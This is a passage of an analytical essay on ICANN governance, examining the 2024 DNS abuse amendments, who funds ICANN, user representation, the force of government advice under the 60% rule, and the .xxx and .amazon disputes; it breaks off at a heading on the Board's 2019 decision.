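Failing to vote on a contract amendment counts as voting no, so registrars with slightly more than a tenth of the adjusted total can defeat one by ignoring it. ICANN's Board must also approve an amendment, but users, governments and other businesses have no vote. The contracts let the Board impose an amendment that the companies have refused, but only for a compelling reason in the public interest.

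### The 2024 amendments on DNS abuse

The best recent example of this route concerns the criminal use of domain names. ICANN's contracts define DNS abuse as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of these.

Registrars already had a duty to "take reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond appropriately" to reports of abuse. In *Registries and registrars vote ‘Yes’ to new DNS abuse rules*, Murphy (2023) called this duty "pretty vague and barely enforceable". A registrar could read a report, do nothing, and claim that this was an appropriate response.

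In November 2022, the registries and registrars themselves proposed a stricter duty. ICANN also accepted the limits they proposed for the talks. The amendments would not cover harmful website content or access to registration data, and neither group would have to pass duties on to the other. Negotiators for ICANN and the companies then wrote the text.

Outsiders could first comment formally when ICANN published the draft on May 29, 2023. Anyone could submit comments until mid-July and ask questions at public sessions. ICANN published a summary of the comments at the end of August, and voting opened on October 9. The amendments had met every voting threshold by November 7, a month before voting closed. The Board approved them in January 2024, and they took effect on April 5.

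A registrar with actionable evidence that someone is using a domain for DNS abuse must now act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse. It must also make its abuse contact easy to find and confirm receipt of each report. Registries have a similar duty to act, and must also check their domains periodically for abuse and keep statistics.

The amendments set no deadline and leave the choice of action to the company. The negotiators considered stricter instructions but feared they would harm innocent people whose websites criminals had broken into. Suspending the domain would stop the phishing page, but it would also take down the victim's site and email. This is a good reason for some discretion, but it doesn't explain the lack of a deadline for domains that criminals registered themselves.

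A member of the registrars' negotiating team, writing for the registrar EuroDNS, said the amendments were "not within the policy realm" and so needed the companies' approval. But duties on abuse did not have to be set by amendment, since ICANN acknowledged that the GNSO could develop further ones in a process open to the whole community. Negotiation was probably faster than a full policy process, taking seventeen months from the first proposal to when the duties took effect. But it also let the companies decide with ICANN which topics to exclude before anyone else saw a draft.

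ICANN has enforced the new duties. In the first six months, it opened 192 investigations and sent formal breach notices to one registry and one registrar. It also included the duties in an audit of 21 generic domains that ended in October 2025, according to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance*. On August 27, 2026, it ended the accreditation of Trustname, a registrar with a reputation for ignoring complaints. People had spent months trying to get Trustname to act on phishing reports, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). ICANN terminated a second registrar, IPIP, around the same time, but for other failures, including unpaid fees (CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*).

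Many of the 192 investigations could have ended when the company suspended the domain, so two breach notices are not necessarily a sign of leniency. Complaint counts are also of little help, because many reports contain no usable evidence. According to CircleID's *ICANN's New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement*, ICANN began to separate allegations from actionable complaints in its published data only in 2026.

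The companies asked for a stricter rule and voted for it by large margins, and one registrar has lost its accreditation under it. These events do not fit the simplest version of the capture theory. A subtler version fits better, because the rule requires action only after someone has evidence of abuse and so does little to stop criminals from registering domains.

That gap is the subject of a dispute over a report by Interisle, a consulting firm. The i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that Interisle had relied on broad blocklists, which may include a domain because of its poor reputation rather than evidence that would justify action by a registrar (CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*). Interisle replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that the blocklists are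 reliable, that criminals register domains on an industrial scale, and that policy has to prevent this as well as respond to it. The i2Coalition has a point that a listing alone should not be enough to take down someone's website. But its objection is weaker against the case for prevention, because even imperfect lists can show that certain companies sell domains to criminals in bulk.

Preventing abuse usually means checking customers before a sale, which costs registrars money and drives some buyers away, so a body with an industry veto would be slow to require it. But the GNSO Council did open formal policy work on abuse in January 2026, according to CADE's *ICANN briefing*. One proposal would make registrars check other domains associated with a known case of abuse. Most commenters supported the idea but wanted safeguards, so that a weak association would not be enough to act against a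 legitimate domain (CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*). If the contracted house rejects a strong version of this rule, critics will have a much better example of capture than the 2024 amendments.

### Who pays for ICANN

ICANN had revenue of $174.4 million in the year to June 2026, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein*, a summary of the audited accounts. Registries paid $97.8 million and registrars $67.3 million, together about 95% of the total. One registry and one registrar together accounted for 38%. The two are unnamed in the accounts but are probably Verisign and GoDaddy, the largest registry and registrar. Country-code operators contributed $2.3 million voluntarily.

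In the nine months to March 2026, 69% of the funding for ICANN's regular operations came from fees that rise with the number of domain registrations (ICANN, 2026). ICANN therefore earns more when companies sell more names, including names that criminals buy.

Registrars help fund ICANN and vote each year on part of what they pay. Industry pays for many regulators, including Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and funding alone does not give it control of them. ICANN's Board sets the fees that registrars vote on, and registrars that together paid at least half of the previous year's total must approve them, according to NicNames' *ICANN Registrars Approve FY26 Registrar-Level Fees Following Majority Vote* (2025). Only 99 of 2,447 eligible registrars voted in 2025. In 2026, registrars with 73.1% of the voting weight approved the fees, those with 0.7% opposed them, and the rest did not vote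 (Votenet's *Certification of Results and Audit Report on Activity and Integrity* (2026)).

Registrars could not easily cut off ICANN's funding. If they rejected the fees, ICANN's contracts with registries would let it collect the money from the registries instead. ICANN's reserve fund held $212 million in March 2026, enough for about a year and a half of regular operations. Any influence from the money is probably less direct. ICANN's staff and directors know which companies fund the budget, and a policy that sharply reduced registrations would also reduce ICANN's income. Nobody has shown that this dependence changed a particular decision, and it would be hard to prove.

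### Elected directors, user groups and unpaid work

ICANN's original plan had a much stronger counterweight. Nine of the nineteen seats on its first full Board were to represent internet users at large. Users elected only five of the nine, in an online vote in 2000. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could register to vote. Besides Karl Auerbach, the winners included another critic of ICANN, Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

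Only about 34,000 people voted, 130 of them in Africa. In parts of Asia, companies and national campaigns signed up large numbers of voters to support candidates from their own countries. Opponents of the elections argued that such a small electorate was easy to manipulate and could not represent the world's internet users. Those were real problems, and the elections might well have led to a different kind of capture. But ICANN abolished the elections after one attempt, without trying to fix them. Users then had no voting director until 2010, when the At-Large community gained its present seat.

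The ALAC, which now speaks for individual users, has fifteen members. Five regional organisations choose two each, and the Nominating Committee chooses the other five. The regional organisations consist mainly of local groups that the ALAC certifies, so a user outside these organisations has almost no say in who represents them. The ALAC can send only a non-voting liaison to the GNSO Council. But non-commercial groups have six votes there, and some of their members defend users' interests, particularly on privacy and free expression.

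Lu Heng, whose company leases internet addresses, argued in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* that fifteen people can advise on the interests of billions of users but cannot represent them. He distinguished a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, from a principal, who authorises it. The average session at ICANN's March 2026 meeting in Mumbai had 47 people in the room, which Lu argued was too few to give anyone a mandate. This is a fair criticism of any claim that ICANN is democratic, but Lu wants those who make binding decisions to answer to network operators, which would give individual users even less influence.

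Participation takes time, as Mueller also noted, and this is a bigger burden for volunteers than for a registry's policy manager, who is paid to attend meetings. ICANN covers travel for some participants, but user representatives also face its well-paid staff. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported from ICANN's tax return that nine people there earned $500,000 or more in the year to June 2025. Issues can take years to settle, and volunteers who can't keep attending may lose ground they gained at earlier meetings.

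Leibovitch would replace ICANN's single structure with something like the arrangement for air travel, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, is separate from the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. In a message that appears below the reply from Cohen (2024), Leibovitch argued that each body keeps the other in check, which prevents complete capture by either governments or companies. Under this arrangement, the industry would lose its built-in veto over public rules, but governments would regain the votes that ICANN's founders wanted to avoid. Leibovitch does not explain in the message how users would gain a vote in either body.

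### The companies' reply

Registries and registrars answer that they should have a large say because they have to do the work. A registrar has to hire people to carry out a new duty and can lose its business if it fails, while a trademark lawyer or a government official can support the duty at no cost. ICANN's bylaws support this argument up to a point, since they require ICANN to ensure that "those entities most affected can assist in the policy development process". But assisting falls short of a veto, and people who hold domain names or lose money to phishing are also greatly affected.

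A better reply is that industry consent makes rules easier to enforce. ICANN's authority rests on contracts, and a registrar that voted for a duty cannot easily claim later that ICANN had no right to impose it. The negotiator who wrote for EuroDNS described the abuse amendments as a "cross-border mandate", something a national law could not easily provide. OpenSRS, a wholesale service of the registrar Tucows, presented them as proof that the companies were committed to fighting abuse, and GoDaddy's post for CircleID (2023) called the vote a notable step in a collective effort.

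This explains why the companies' consent is useful, but not why they need such strong protection in their contracts. ICANN controls entry to the market, so it could ask for a threshold below 90% or refuse to rule out topics before talks begin. But the existing companies would have to agree to a lower threshold, and they have little reason to.

The companies also object to being treated as a single interest. Registrars compete with each other for customers, and they pay wholesale prices to registries, so the two groups often want different rules. Verisign and a rival have fought for years over .web. ICANN's rules also limit any one company's influence by allowing no more than one of its officers, directors or employees on the GNSO Council at a time (ICANN (2018)).

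Competition makes it harder for the companies to act together, but they still share an interest in low compliance costs and light penalties. Competition may also explain why they proposed the abuse amendments. A registrar that pays staff to deal with phishing reports has higher costs than one that ignores them, so careful registrars benefit when ICANN makes the others do the same work. The industry's and the public's interests were fairly close on abuse, but they are further apart on prices, which the picket fence excludes from community policymaking.

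### Trademark owners and staff as the captors

Some critics think that a different group, such as trademark owners, captured ICANN. Trademark owners won a major early victory in 1999, when ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which lets them take over domain names that others registered in bad faith. The trademark owner chooses which approved organisation will hear the case, so these organisations have a commercial reason to please trademark owners.

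Nat Cohen, an investor in domain names, complained that the organisations choose who decides each case and that ICANN does not supervise them. Investors like Cohen can lose valuable names in these cases, so he has an obvious interest. But the weakness he describes is real, because ICANN requires people to accept the procedure while leaving others to run it.

But one early victory does not show that trademark owners control ICANN. They share six of the GNSO Council's twenty votes with other businesses and internet providers, and they sometimes lose on important matters. In May 2026 the Council approved a procedure for withdrawing policy recommendations that the Board had already adopted. The trademark owners' group, the Intellectual Property Constituency, voted against the procedure and called it contrary to the bylaws (IPC, 2026).

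The other group that might control ICANN is its staff. They work on its business full time, know the history of each issue and negotiate contracts on its behalf, while most directors and volunteers have other jobs. They also benefit when ICANN grows. The programme for new generic domains, which Domain Brief reported cost $39.1 million in the year to June 2026, will bring in more fee-paying registries. Cohen noted that ICANN says it cannot negotiate the prices in its contracts with registries, though it presumably negotiates with other contractors, such as its office cleaners. If he is right, staff have more discretion than they admit and choose not to use it against the largest registry.

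Staff influence the pace of work and the wording of drafts, but they cannot adopt a consensus policy or impose an ordinary global amendment on the companies. The trademark group also complained in its statement that ICANN and its community often "simply can't get things done". That is likely where several groups can each block a decision, and would be odd if staff were in charge.

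## How far government advice binds ICANN

ICANN's defenders and critics disagree about how much power governments have in it. Governments advise ICANN through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), and the Board can refuse their advice, as it did in 2011 when it approved .xxx. But "advisory" understates governments' influence, because the Board must try to negotiate a solution before it can finally refuse advice that no government in the GAC has objected to. The Board has no such duty to any other advisory committee.

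### From advice to a decision

ICANN's bylaws and the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2016) together set out the procedure:

1. The GAC's members try to agree on a text. They have consensus when there is general agreement and no member formally objects. Nobody has to vote in favour, so a government that dislikes the text can let it through by staying silent.
2. The GAC sends its advice to the Board in writing, with reasons, and says whether it is consensus advice. If members cannot reach consensus, the chair reports the full range of their views.
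3. The Board must take the advice into account. If it decides to do something inconsistent with the advice, it must tell the GAC and explain why.
4. The Board can reject consensus advice only by a 60% vote. The two sides must then try, in good faith and without undue delay, to find a "mutually acceptable solution".
5. If they fail, the Board can go ahead. It must give its reasons in its final decision, and governments keep whatever powers they have under their own laws.

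The GAC can also send advice that a member has objected to, according to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* (2017). The Board must consider such advice and explain any decision not to follow it, but it needs no special majority to reject it and has no duty to negotiate.

Consensus advice from the GAC can come from little more than a third of its members, because a third make a quorum and decisions stand even if a member was absent. Only 67 members attended the October 2026 meeting in Bali, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*, while the committee had 182 members in 2024. But any government in the room can block consensus advice.

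### What 60% means on a board of sixteen

Under the bylaws, the Board can reject consensus advice only if at least 60 per cent of the directors present vote to do so. That is ten votes if all sixteen attend, but nine directors are enough for a meeting when every seat is filled. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against rejection.

| Directors present | Simple majority | 60% | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
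| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The 60% rule requires at most one vote more than a simple majority, and no extra vote when ten directors are present. The extra vote could decide a close case, but a Board clearly opposed to a piece of advice will have little trouble reaching the threshold. The duty to negotiate probably matters more, because it applies however large the majority is and has no fixed deadline.

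The outcome is less clear when a vote to reject falls just short. With nine votes out of sixteen, the Board could not reject the advice, but the working group that designed the rule said the rule created no new duty to carry advice out. The Board's own plan would probably stall until the Board and the governments agree or another director changes position.

### The two-thirds proposal of 2014

Before 2016, the Board could reject any GAC advice by a simple majority, though it then had to look for a solution with the GAC. A 2011 post on CircleID suggested raising the threshold so that the Board would adopt consensus advice unless more than 66% of its members voted against it. A joint working group of the Board and the GAC also recommended a two-thirds threshold, as did a later accountability review. They argued for consistency, since the Board already needed two-thirds to reject policy recommendations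 from the GNSO and the ccNSO.

On August 15, 2014, ICANN asked for comments on a bylaw change to that effect. The proposal in ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) was stronger than ICANN's current rule. It covered all GAC advice, not only consensus advice, and it required two-thirds of the directors eligible to vote, including absent ones. With sixteen eligible directors, the Board would always have needed eleven votes.

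CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) called the proposal a "governmental veto" that would turn ICANN into a government regulatory agency. DotConnectAfrica Trust, whose bid for .africa the GAC had opposed, asked the Board not to adopt the proposal, in CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014). The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, argued that the United States should withdraw its support for the IANA transition if the change went through. It also reported that the Board had already decided informally not to reject GAC advice without a two-thirds vote.

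The most detailed objections came from the Noncommercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG), whose members sit on the GNSO Council. NCSG argued that governments could already take part in GNSO working groups and comment on drafts. If governments could also wait until the end and send the Board advice that was hard to refuse, it said, they would have less reason to join in early, and groups that had lost in the GNSO would start lobbying them instead. NCSG also thought the timing was terrible, because NTIA had just ruled out a government-led successor.

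The point about incentives was good. The comparison with the GNSO was also weaker than it looked, because companies, users and governments can all help develop GNSO recommendations, whereas only governments produce GAC advice. But "veto" was an exaggeration, since eleven directors could still have rejected advice that every government in the GAC supported.

ICANN never put the proposal into its bylaws. When the accountability working group finished its plan in February 2016, the bylaws still had no special threshold for rejecting government advice.

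### The fear of majority voting

The fight over the proposal had also drawn attention to the risk that the GAC would abandon its consensus rule. The GAC could change the rule itself, by a simple majority of the members present at a meeting, followed by 60 days of consultation and a second vote, and some members had said they wanted to. If the GAC switched to majority voting, 80 governments might send the Board advice that 60 others opposed. The Board would have to negotiate over that advice, so a private corporation would in effect be arbitrating between states.

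The accountability working group tested its plan against possible failures, including a GAC switch to majority voting. NTIA treated this case as a direct test of whether the transition would expand governments' role. The group could not tell the GAC how to make decisions, so it proposed limiting the ICANN board's duty to negotiate to advice that no GAC member had formally objected to. The GAC could still adopt majority voting, but would gain little from doing so.

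Several governments objected, and finding a compromise took months. According to CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016), the group went through these versions:

- Brazil proposed a two-thirds threshold and wanted each advisory committee to define consensus for itself. Others thought this would bind the Board more tightly without keeping the GAC to real consensus.
- Denmark and a group of European governments proposed two-thirds for advice with no objections. The Board could reject advice that only a very small minority opposed by a simple majority, but would still have to negotiate over it.
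- A draft of November 24, 2015 dropped the two-thirds threshold and referred to advice with "broad support" and no "significant objection". It also failed to win enough support.
- A later draft combined two-thirds with full consensus, but the group could not agree on that either.

In February 2016, the group settled on full consensus and 60% in Recommendation 11 of its final plan. In return for the 60% threshold, governments accepted a limit on their vote in the Empowered Community. Some members still thought the result discriminated against the GAC. Others thought governments should have to choose between their special advisory status and a vote in the Empowered Community.

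The 60% threshold made united governments slightly harder to overrule, but the 2016 changes also made it much easier for the Board to reject advice on which governments were divided. Until then, the Board had to seek a solution with the GAC even over that kind of advice.

CCWG-Accountability left a gap by accepting that the GAC could decide how its members raise objections. It gave the example of a rule that would stop a single country from maintaining an objection that no other country joined. Under such a rule, the GAC might claim consensus for advice that one government still opposed. Someone would probably challenge that claim, because the bylaws require the absence of "any formal objection".

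The GAC has not taken that route. Its *Operating Principles* (2025) changed two provisions on its officers, and the revision that members opened in June 2026 dealt with numbering and outdated wording, according to an ICANN transcript (2026). The working group's co-chair said further amendments were still under discussion.

### Why the GAC sits out challenges to its own advice

The limit governments accepted is called the GAC carve-out. Without it, governments could have influenced a decision twice, first by advising the Board and then by helping to block a challenge in the Empowered Community.

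Suppose the GAC sends consensus advice that ICANN should pay for more officials to attend its meetings, and the Board budgets for this because of the advice. The ALAC wants the money to go to volunteers, so it petitions to reject the budget. If the GAC could vote, it would need only one ally to save the budget. Under the carve-out, the GAC may give its views, but they do not count as support or objection, and the petition needs support from only three of the four remaining participants, including the ALAC.

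The Board triggers the carve-out by stating in its resolution that GAC consensus advice was a "material factor". This is a weakness because the Board is judging its own motives, and because admitting that the advice mattered makes the decision easier to overturn. The carve-out does not cover advice given without full consensus, so governments keep their vote even when such advice has influenced the Board. In an attempt to recall the whole Board, governments lose their vote only if an independent panel has already found that the Board broke ICANN's rules by following their advice.

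The carve-out does little to help a company whose application the Board rejects on governments' advice. The company still has to bring its own Independent Review Process case, as Amazon did over .amazon. The Board cannot defend a breach of the bylaws by citing governments' advice.

### The .xxx vote

The clearest case of the Board overruling governments is .xxx, a domain for pornography that the Bush administration had opposed. ICANN rejected ICM Registry's application for the domain in 2007, and ICM sought independent review. The panel found that the Board had been inconsistent in reversing its earlier view that the application met ICANN's criteria. The Board took up the application again in 2010.

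That December, the Board decided that signing a contract with ICM would conflict with three items of GAC advice, so it began formal consultations. Directors met the GAC in Brussels and again in San Francisco. Some governments neither supported nor opposed the domain, while others strongly opposed it and warned that countries might block it.

On March 18, 2011, the Board recorded that the two sides had found no solution and approved the contract. The online publication BTW Media reports that the vote was nine to three, with four abstentions.

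The 2011 vote, the best-known test of the Board's independence, shows that the Board can reject government advice. But nine votes out of sixteen is 56%, one vote short of what the present rule requires to reject consensus advice. The advice might not have counted as consensus advice, given how divided governments were, and a director who abstained might have voted differently if the threshold had been higher.

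The refusal also took a long time, as three months of formal consultation came at the end of a much longer dispute. Governments did not cause all of the delay, because the Board's own change of mind had led to the independent review.

### Auctions between charities and companies

The advice on auctions came after the 60% rule and ended in a compromise. Suppose a charity and a software company both apply for .relief. Only one can have it, and if neither withdraws, ICANN holds an auction of last resort, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. The company will usually have more money than the charity.

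In June 2023, the GAC advised the Board to avoid such auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants in the next round of new domains, and suggested looking at alternatives such as drawing lots. The Board put off its answer while it dealt with related policy. On June 8, 2024, it announced that its intended action might be inconsistent with the advice, and began consultations. According to BTW Media, the Board objected that it would be hard to classify applicants by their business plans, that drawing lots might be illegal, and that policy recommendations it had already adopted kept the auctions.

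The GAC then asked for an urgent discussion with the whole community, which led to a proposal to keep the auctions but let applicants name a replacement for their first choice. The charity could, for example, list .reliefaid as its second choice and switch to it instead of bidding against the company. Both sides accepted this, and on January 26, 2025 the Board formally rejected the original advice and adopted the compromise.

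The Board changed its original plan, but not in the way governments had asked. BTW Media calls the pressure "veto-like" because refusing the advice outright would have had such serious consequences. That seems too strong for this case, since the Board kept the auctions and the consultations took less than eight months. The Board's objections were also specific enough for others to work out an answer, which is how the duty to negotiate should work.

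The compromise may not help charities much, because a second choice is useful only if there is another good name that nobody else wants. CircleID's *After the Close* reports that the 2026 round's rules also ban private settlements between rival applicants, so applicants have one less way to avoid an auction. The Board was due to begin considering what to do with any auction proceeds in October 2026, CircleID reported.

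### Government concerns about the 2026 round

The 2026 round gives governments many more chances to use their influence. It drew more than 1,600 applications, which ICANN (2026) opened to public comment on November 17. A government worried about an application can issue an early warning, which tells the applicant that it may face trouble. The applicant can then change its plans or withdraw before the GAC takes a position. The warning is not GAC advice and does not stop the application.

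So far the GAC has concentrated on general rules. Its reports from Seville in June and Bali in October contained no consensus advice. In the Bali report, it asked for three things:

- The proposed rule on checking other domains associated with a known case of abuse should be in force before any new top-level domain enters the root zone.
- Registrars should verify a customer's contact details before a new domain name starts working. At present they generally have 15 days to do it.
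- ICANN and applicants should, where possible, publish the letters of support that applicants often need for geographic names and community applications.

Governments are also concerned about languages. Only 21 applications, just over 1% of the total, were for internationalized names, such as those in Arabic or Chinese script, according to CircleID's *Low IDN Applications Raise Concerns for ICANN’s 2026 New gTLD Round*. GAC advice can do little about that now, because the Board can only approve applications that were submitted.

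### Why the Board rarely says no

The Board seems to rarely reject consensus advice openly. The advice may usually be good, or officials and ICANN's policy groups may settle their differences early, leaving nothing to reject. Directors may also think the advice is wrong but give in because they expect to fall short of the 60% vote needed to reject it, or because they fear that governments will regulate registries and registrars directly.

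Counting rejections cannot distinguish between these explanations. ICANN keeps a public register of GAC advice and the Board's responses, but its labels can be misleading. As BTW Media points out, "accepted" may mean that the Board agrees with the aim but not the method, and "closed" may mean only that it has replied. BTW Media wants the register to include the Board's initial position, the alternatives it considered, the exact vote with abstentions, and what changed during consultation.

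The Board's initial position would be the most useful addition to the public record. If the advice persuaded the Board, its reasons for changing course should include facts or arguments missing from its earlier papers. If the two sides settled early, successive drafts would show the policy changing while officials were taking part in the work. If the Board gave in to pressure, the record would show it raising objections and later dropping them without answering them. These documents would not reveal what individual directors were thinking, but they would give outsiders much better evidence than they have now.

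It would also help to compare consensus advice with advice that has no special protection, such as the ALAC's. If the Board followed consensus advice much more often, the 60% rule and the duty to negotiate might be the reason. But the difference might also arise because a text that no government objects to is likely to be milder and easier to accept.

The requests from Bali are a small test of this kind. Registrars say they are willing to keep discussing when to verify customers' details, and the GAC wants those talks to continue until ICANN's meeting in Lisbon in March 2027. The GAC did not make its request as consensus advice, so the Board could refuse it by a simple majority without having to negotiate. If registrars end up checking customers before their domains go live, governments will have got what they wanted without the 60% rule.

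## The dispute over the .amazon domain

Governments came close to having a veto in 2013, when the GAC advised ICANN by consensus not to give .amazon to the retailer Amazon, and ICANN refused the company's application. Amazon challenged the refusal through an Independent Review Process (IRP) and won in 2017. It has run the domain since 2020, although the eight governments of the Amazon region never agreed to this.

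### A brand and a river

In April 2012, Amazon applied for .amazon and for the same name in Japanese and Chinese characters. The company had registered "Amazon" as a trademark in more than 170 countries. ICANN's rulebook for that round of applications, the Applicant Guidebook, banned some geographic names and required government consent for others, such as the names of cities and provinces. According to *Final Declaration* (Bonner, O'Brien and Matz, 2017), the ruling of the panel that later heard the company's case, "Amazon" was not on any of the Guidebook's lists, and the application for .amazon scored 41 out of 41 in ICANN's first evaluation.

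But the Guidebook let governments object to unlisted names if an application raised "sensitivities". Consensus GAC advice against an application created a "strong presumption" that the Board should refuse it. An ICANN executive later testified that fewer than 20 of the round's roughly 1,900 applications had drawn GAC advice.

Brazil and Peru sent Amazon an early warning in November 2012, with the support of Bolivia, Ecuador and Guyana. They gave three reasons:

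- A private company would hold a name that others might want to use to protect the region or serve its people.
- The name matched part of the English name of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization (ACTO), through which the region's eight governments work together.
- None of those governments supported the application.

Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay made a broader argument in their *Statement on ".amazon" and other strings containing geographic names* (2013). They wrote that communities in the region had a culture and identity "directly connected with the name", and that the issue was a matter of principle. They cited GAC principles from 2007, under which ICANN should avoid place names unless the relevant governments agree. But the United States pointed out that the GAC had accepted ICANN's narrower definition of a geographic name in 2011.

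### Consensus through American silence

*GAC to kill off .amazon* (Murphy, 2013) reports that the United States refused to join a consensus against .amazon when the GAC met in Beijing in April 2013. Before the next meeting, in Durban in July, the United States offered to abstain on .amazon and six other names if no agreement with the applicants could be reached (NTIA, *U.S. Statement on Geographic Names in Advance of ICANN Durban Meeting*, 2013). It still saw no international consensus that governments had inherent rights in geographic terms.

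The Internet Governance Project accused NTIA of abandoning free expression and American business interests to appease other governments. In *America has Amazon's back in gTLD fight at ICANN 66*, Murphy (2019) linked the abstention to the Snowden disclosures and Brazil's anger at the United States. This link is plausible, but NTIA did not give it as a reason in its statement.

In Durban, about eighteen delegates backed Brazil and Peru. Peru's representative said, wrongly, that "Amazon" was on the Guidebook's list of geographic names. The chair asked whether anyone objected to advising against the applications, and nobody did. The GAC sent its advice to the Board without giving reasons.

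### The community objection

Amazon faced a separate challenge from Alain Pellet, a French law professor whom ICANN had appointed as the round's independent objector. His job was to oppose applications on behalf of the public, and in March 2013 he filed an objection for the people of the Amazon region. The International Chamber of Commerce chose Radicati di Brozolo as the expert to decide the case. According to his decision, *Expert Determination*, Amazon replied that Pellet had professional ties to Brazil and Peru. BTW Media reports that the expert upheld this complaint but went on to consider Pellet's objection.

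Pellet had to prove that the community was clearly defined and strongly associated with the name, that opposition within it was substantial, and that the application would probably cause the community material harm. The expert accepted the association with the name but rejected the objection in January 2014 because Pellet had not shown substantial opposition or probable harm.

The expert thought Brazil and Peru were not seriously opposed, since they had been talking to the company. He was wrong about this because nobody had told him about the GAC's advice of six months earlier. His finding on harm had better support. Amazon had used its brand for almost two decades without any sign of damage to the region, nobody representing the region had applied for .amazon, and other names, such as .amazonia, were still available.

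### ICANN's refusal

A committee acting for ICANN's Board asked another French law professor, Jérôme Passa, whether Brazil and Peru had a legal right to the name. Passa concluded that they had no such right under international law or their own laws. He also concluded that Amazon's trademarks did not entitle it to the domain, so ICANN was legally free to decide either way.

On May 14, 2014, the committee accepted the GAC's advice and refused all three applications. In its resolution, the committee listed eighteen documents it had reviewed and repeated two reasons from the early warning, but did not explain why those reasons justified a refusal. ICANN turned down Amazon's request for reconsideration that August. Amazon offered ACTO's members a compromise in October 2015, which they rejected, and began its IRP case in March 2016.

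### The 2017 ruling

All three panellists decided in Amazon's favour, but Howard Matz disagreed with much of the reasoning of the other two, Robert Bonner and Robert O'Brien. Akram Atallah, an ICANN executive who had attended the committee's meetings, gave the most damaging evidence. He testified that consensus advice set a bar "too high for the Board to say no", and that the committee had not itself examined whether there was a good public policy reason for the advice.

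The majority reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Under the rules of the time, the GAC did not have to explain its advice. (ICANN's bylaws have required it to do so since 2016.)
2. The Board did have to explain its own decisions and reach them independently. It could give consensus advice a great deal of weight but could not treat it as conclusive.
3. A refusal therefore needed a "well-founded" public policy reason that a reader could find somewhere in the record.
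4. The governments' reasons did not meet this test. "Amazon" was not a listed name, the two governments had no legal right to it, and a one-word match with ACTO's English name was unlikely to mislead anyone. Both experts had found that the company's use of the domain would not harm people who might want the name later. Under the Guidebook, losing a name to another applicant did not count as harm by itself.
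5. This left only the GAC's advice to support the refusal. By relying on it alone, the committee had in effect given governments a veto that ICANN's rules did not give them.

The majority also found that the GAC had treated Amazon unfairly. The company had asked to give members written material, and the GAC's chair had refused. The majority held that the GAC had to follow fair procedures because it was part of ICANN, and that its failure to do so made its advice less persuasive.

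The panel rejected some of Amazon's arguments. It found that the GAC had not owed the company reasons. Amazon said the Guidebook had required reasons before it was changed, but the panel ruled that the company had waited too long to challenge the changes. Amazon also complained of discrimination because a Brazilian oil company had received .ipiranga, the name of a famous Brazilian waterway. The panel rejected this complaint because nobody had objected to .ipiranga and the Board had never had to decide on it.

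Matz thought the panel had no authority to judge the GAC's conduct. He also thought the refusal to accept written material had done no harm, because Amazon had lobbied several governments, including Germany's and Britain's, and one of its representatives had spoken at a public session in Durban. He is probably right that the company suffered little, but the majority's rule matters more for a small applicant that cannot afford to lobby governments around the world.

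Matz also believed that the committee had investigated properly, over seven meetings, and had not treated the advice as conclusive. He joined the result because ICANN still could not point to a well-founded reason for its decision. He would have upheld the refusal if Brazil and Peru had provided opinion surveys, statements from native communities, or submissions from historians or scientists, and the GAC had acknowledged them.

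The panel required evidence of harm, which was hard for the governments to provide because their main claim was that they should have a say over a name tied to their territory. A government can sincerely hold that view without being able to show any damage. The panellists were meant to check whether ICANN had followed its own rules, but in deciding whether a reason was well-founded, they also ended up judging public policy.

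Amazon had asked the panel to direct ICANN to grant its applications. The panel instead recommended that ICANN's Board promptly reconsider them and explain why if it refused them again. If the Board decided to let the applications proceed, it should meet the GAC within 60 days. ICANN had to pay the administrative costs, about $320,000.

### Negotiations with the treaty organisation

In October 2017, the Board asked the GAC for the reasons missing from its 2013 advice. The GAC never supplied any. In November it advised ICANN to keep facilitating talks between Amazon and ACTO's members to reach a "mutually acceptable solution to allow for the use of .amazon". The Board treated the new advice as replacing the 2013 advice, but Brazil insisted that the earlier advice still stood.

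Amazon was willing to set names aside for the governments, but they wanted a share in running the domain. In September 2018, they told ICANN that the domain could not go ahead without their consent. Ecuador later explained that the governments wanted Amazon to control names connected with its business, such as kindle.amazon, and each country to reserve names connected with its sovereignty and heritage. The eight countries would also sit on a committee where they could object to other names.

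The two sides hardly negotiated. ICANN's chief executive held discussions with several of the governments in 2018, but further meetings ICANN had scheduled did not take place. ICANN's *GAC* (2019), a transcript, records Brazil's representative, Achilles Zaluar, giving the governments' side in November 2019. He said that some of them did not at first want to bargain over what they saw as their birthright, and that by the time they realised they might lose everything, the political crisis in Venezuela had made it difficult for the eight governments to agree on tactics.

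Zaluar also had regrets about how the governments responded to the company's 2015 offer to share the use and administration of the domain. ICANN had already refused the applications by then, so the governments thought the matter was closed. "Maybe we should have taken it", he said. He said the company's offers after the IRP ruling were much harsher, and that even the governments' own 2019 proposal would have given them less than the 2015 offer. If his account is accurate, the ruling greatly strengthened Amazon's bargaining position.

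### The Board's decision in 2019

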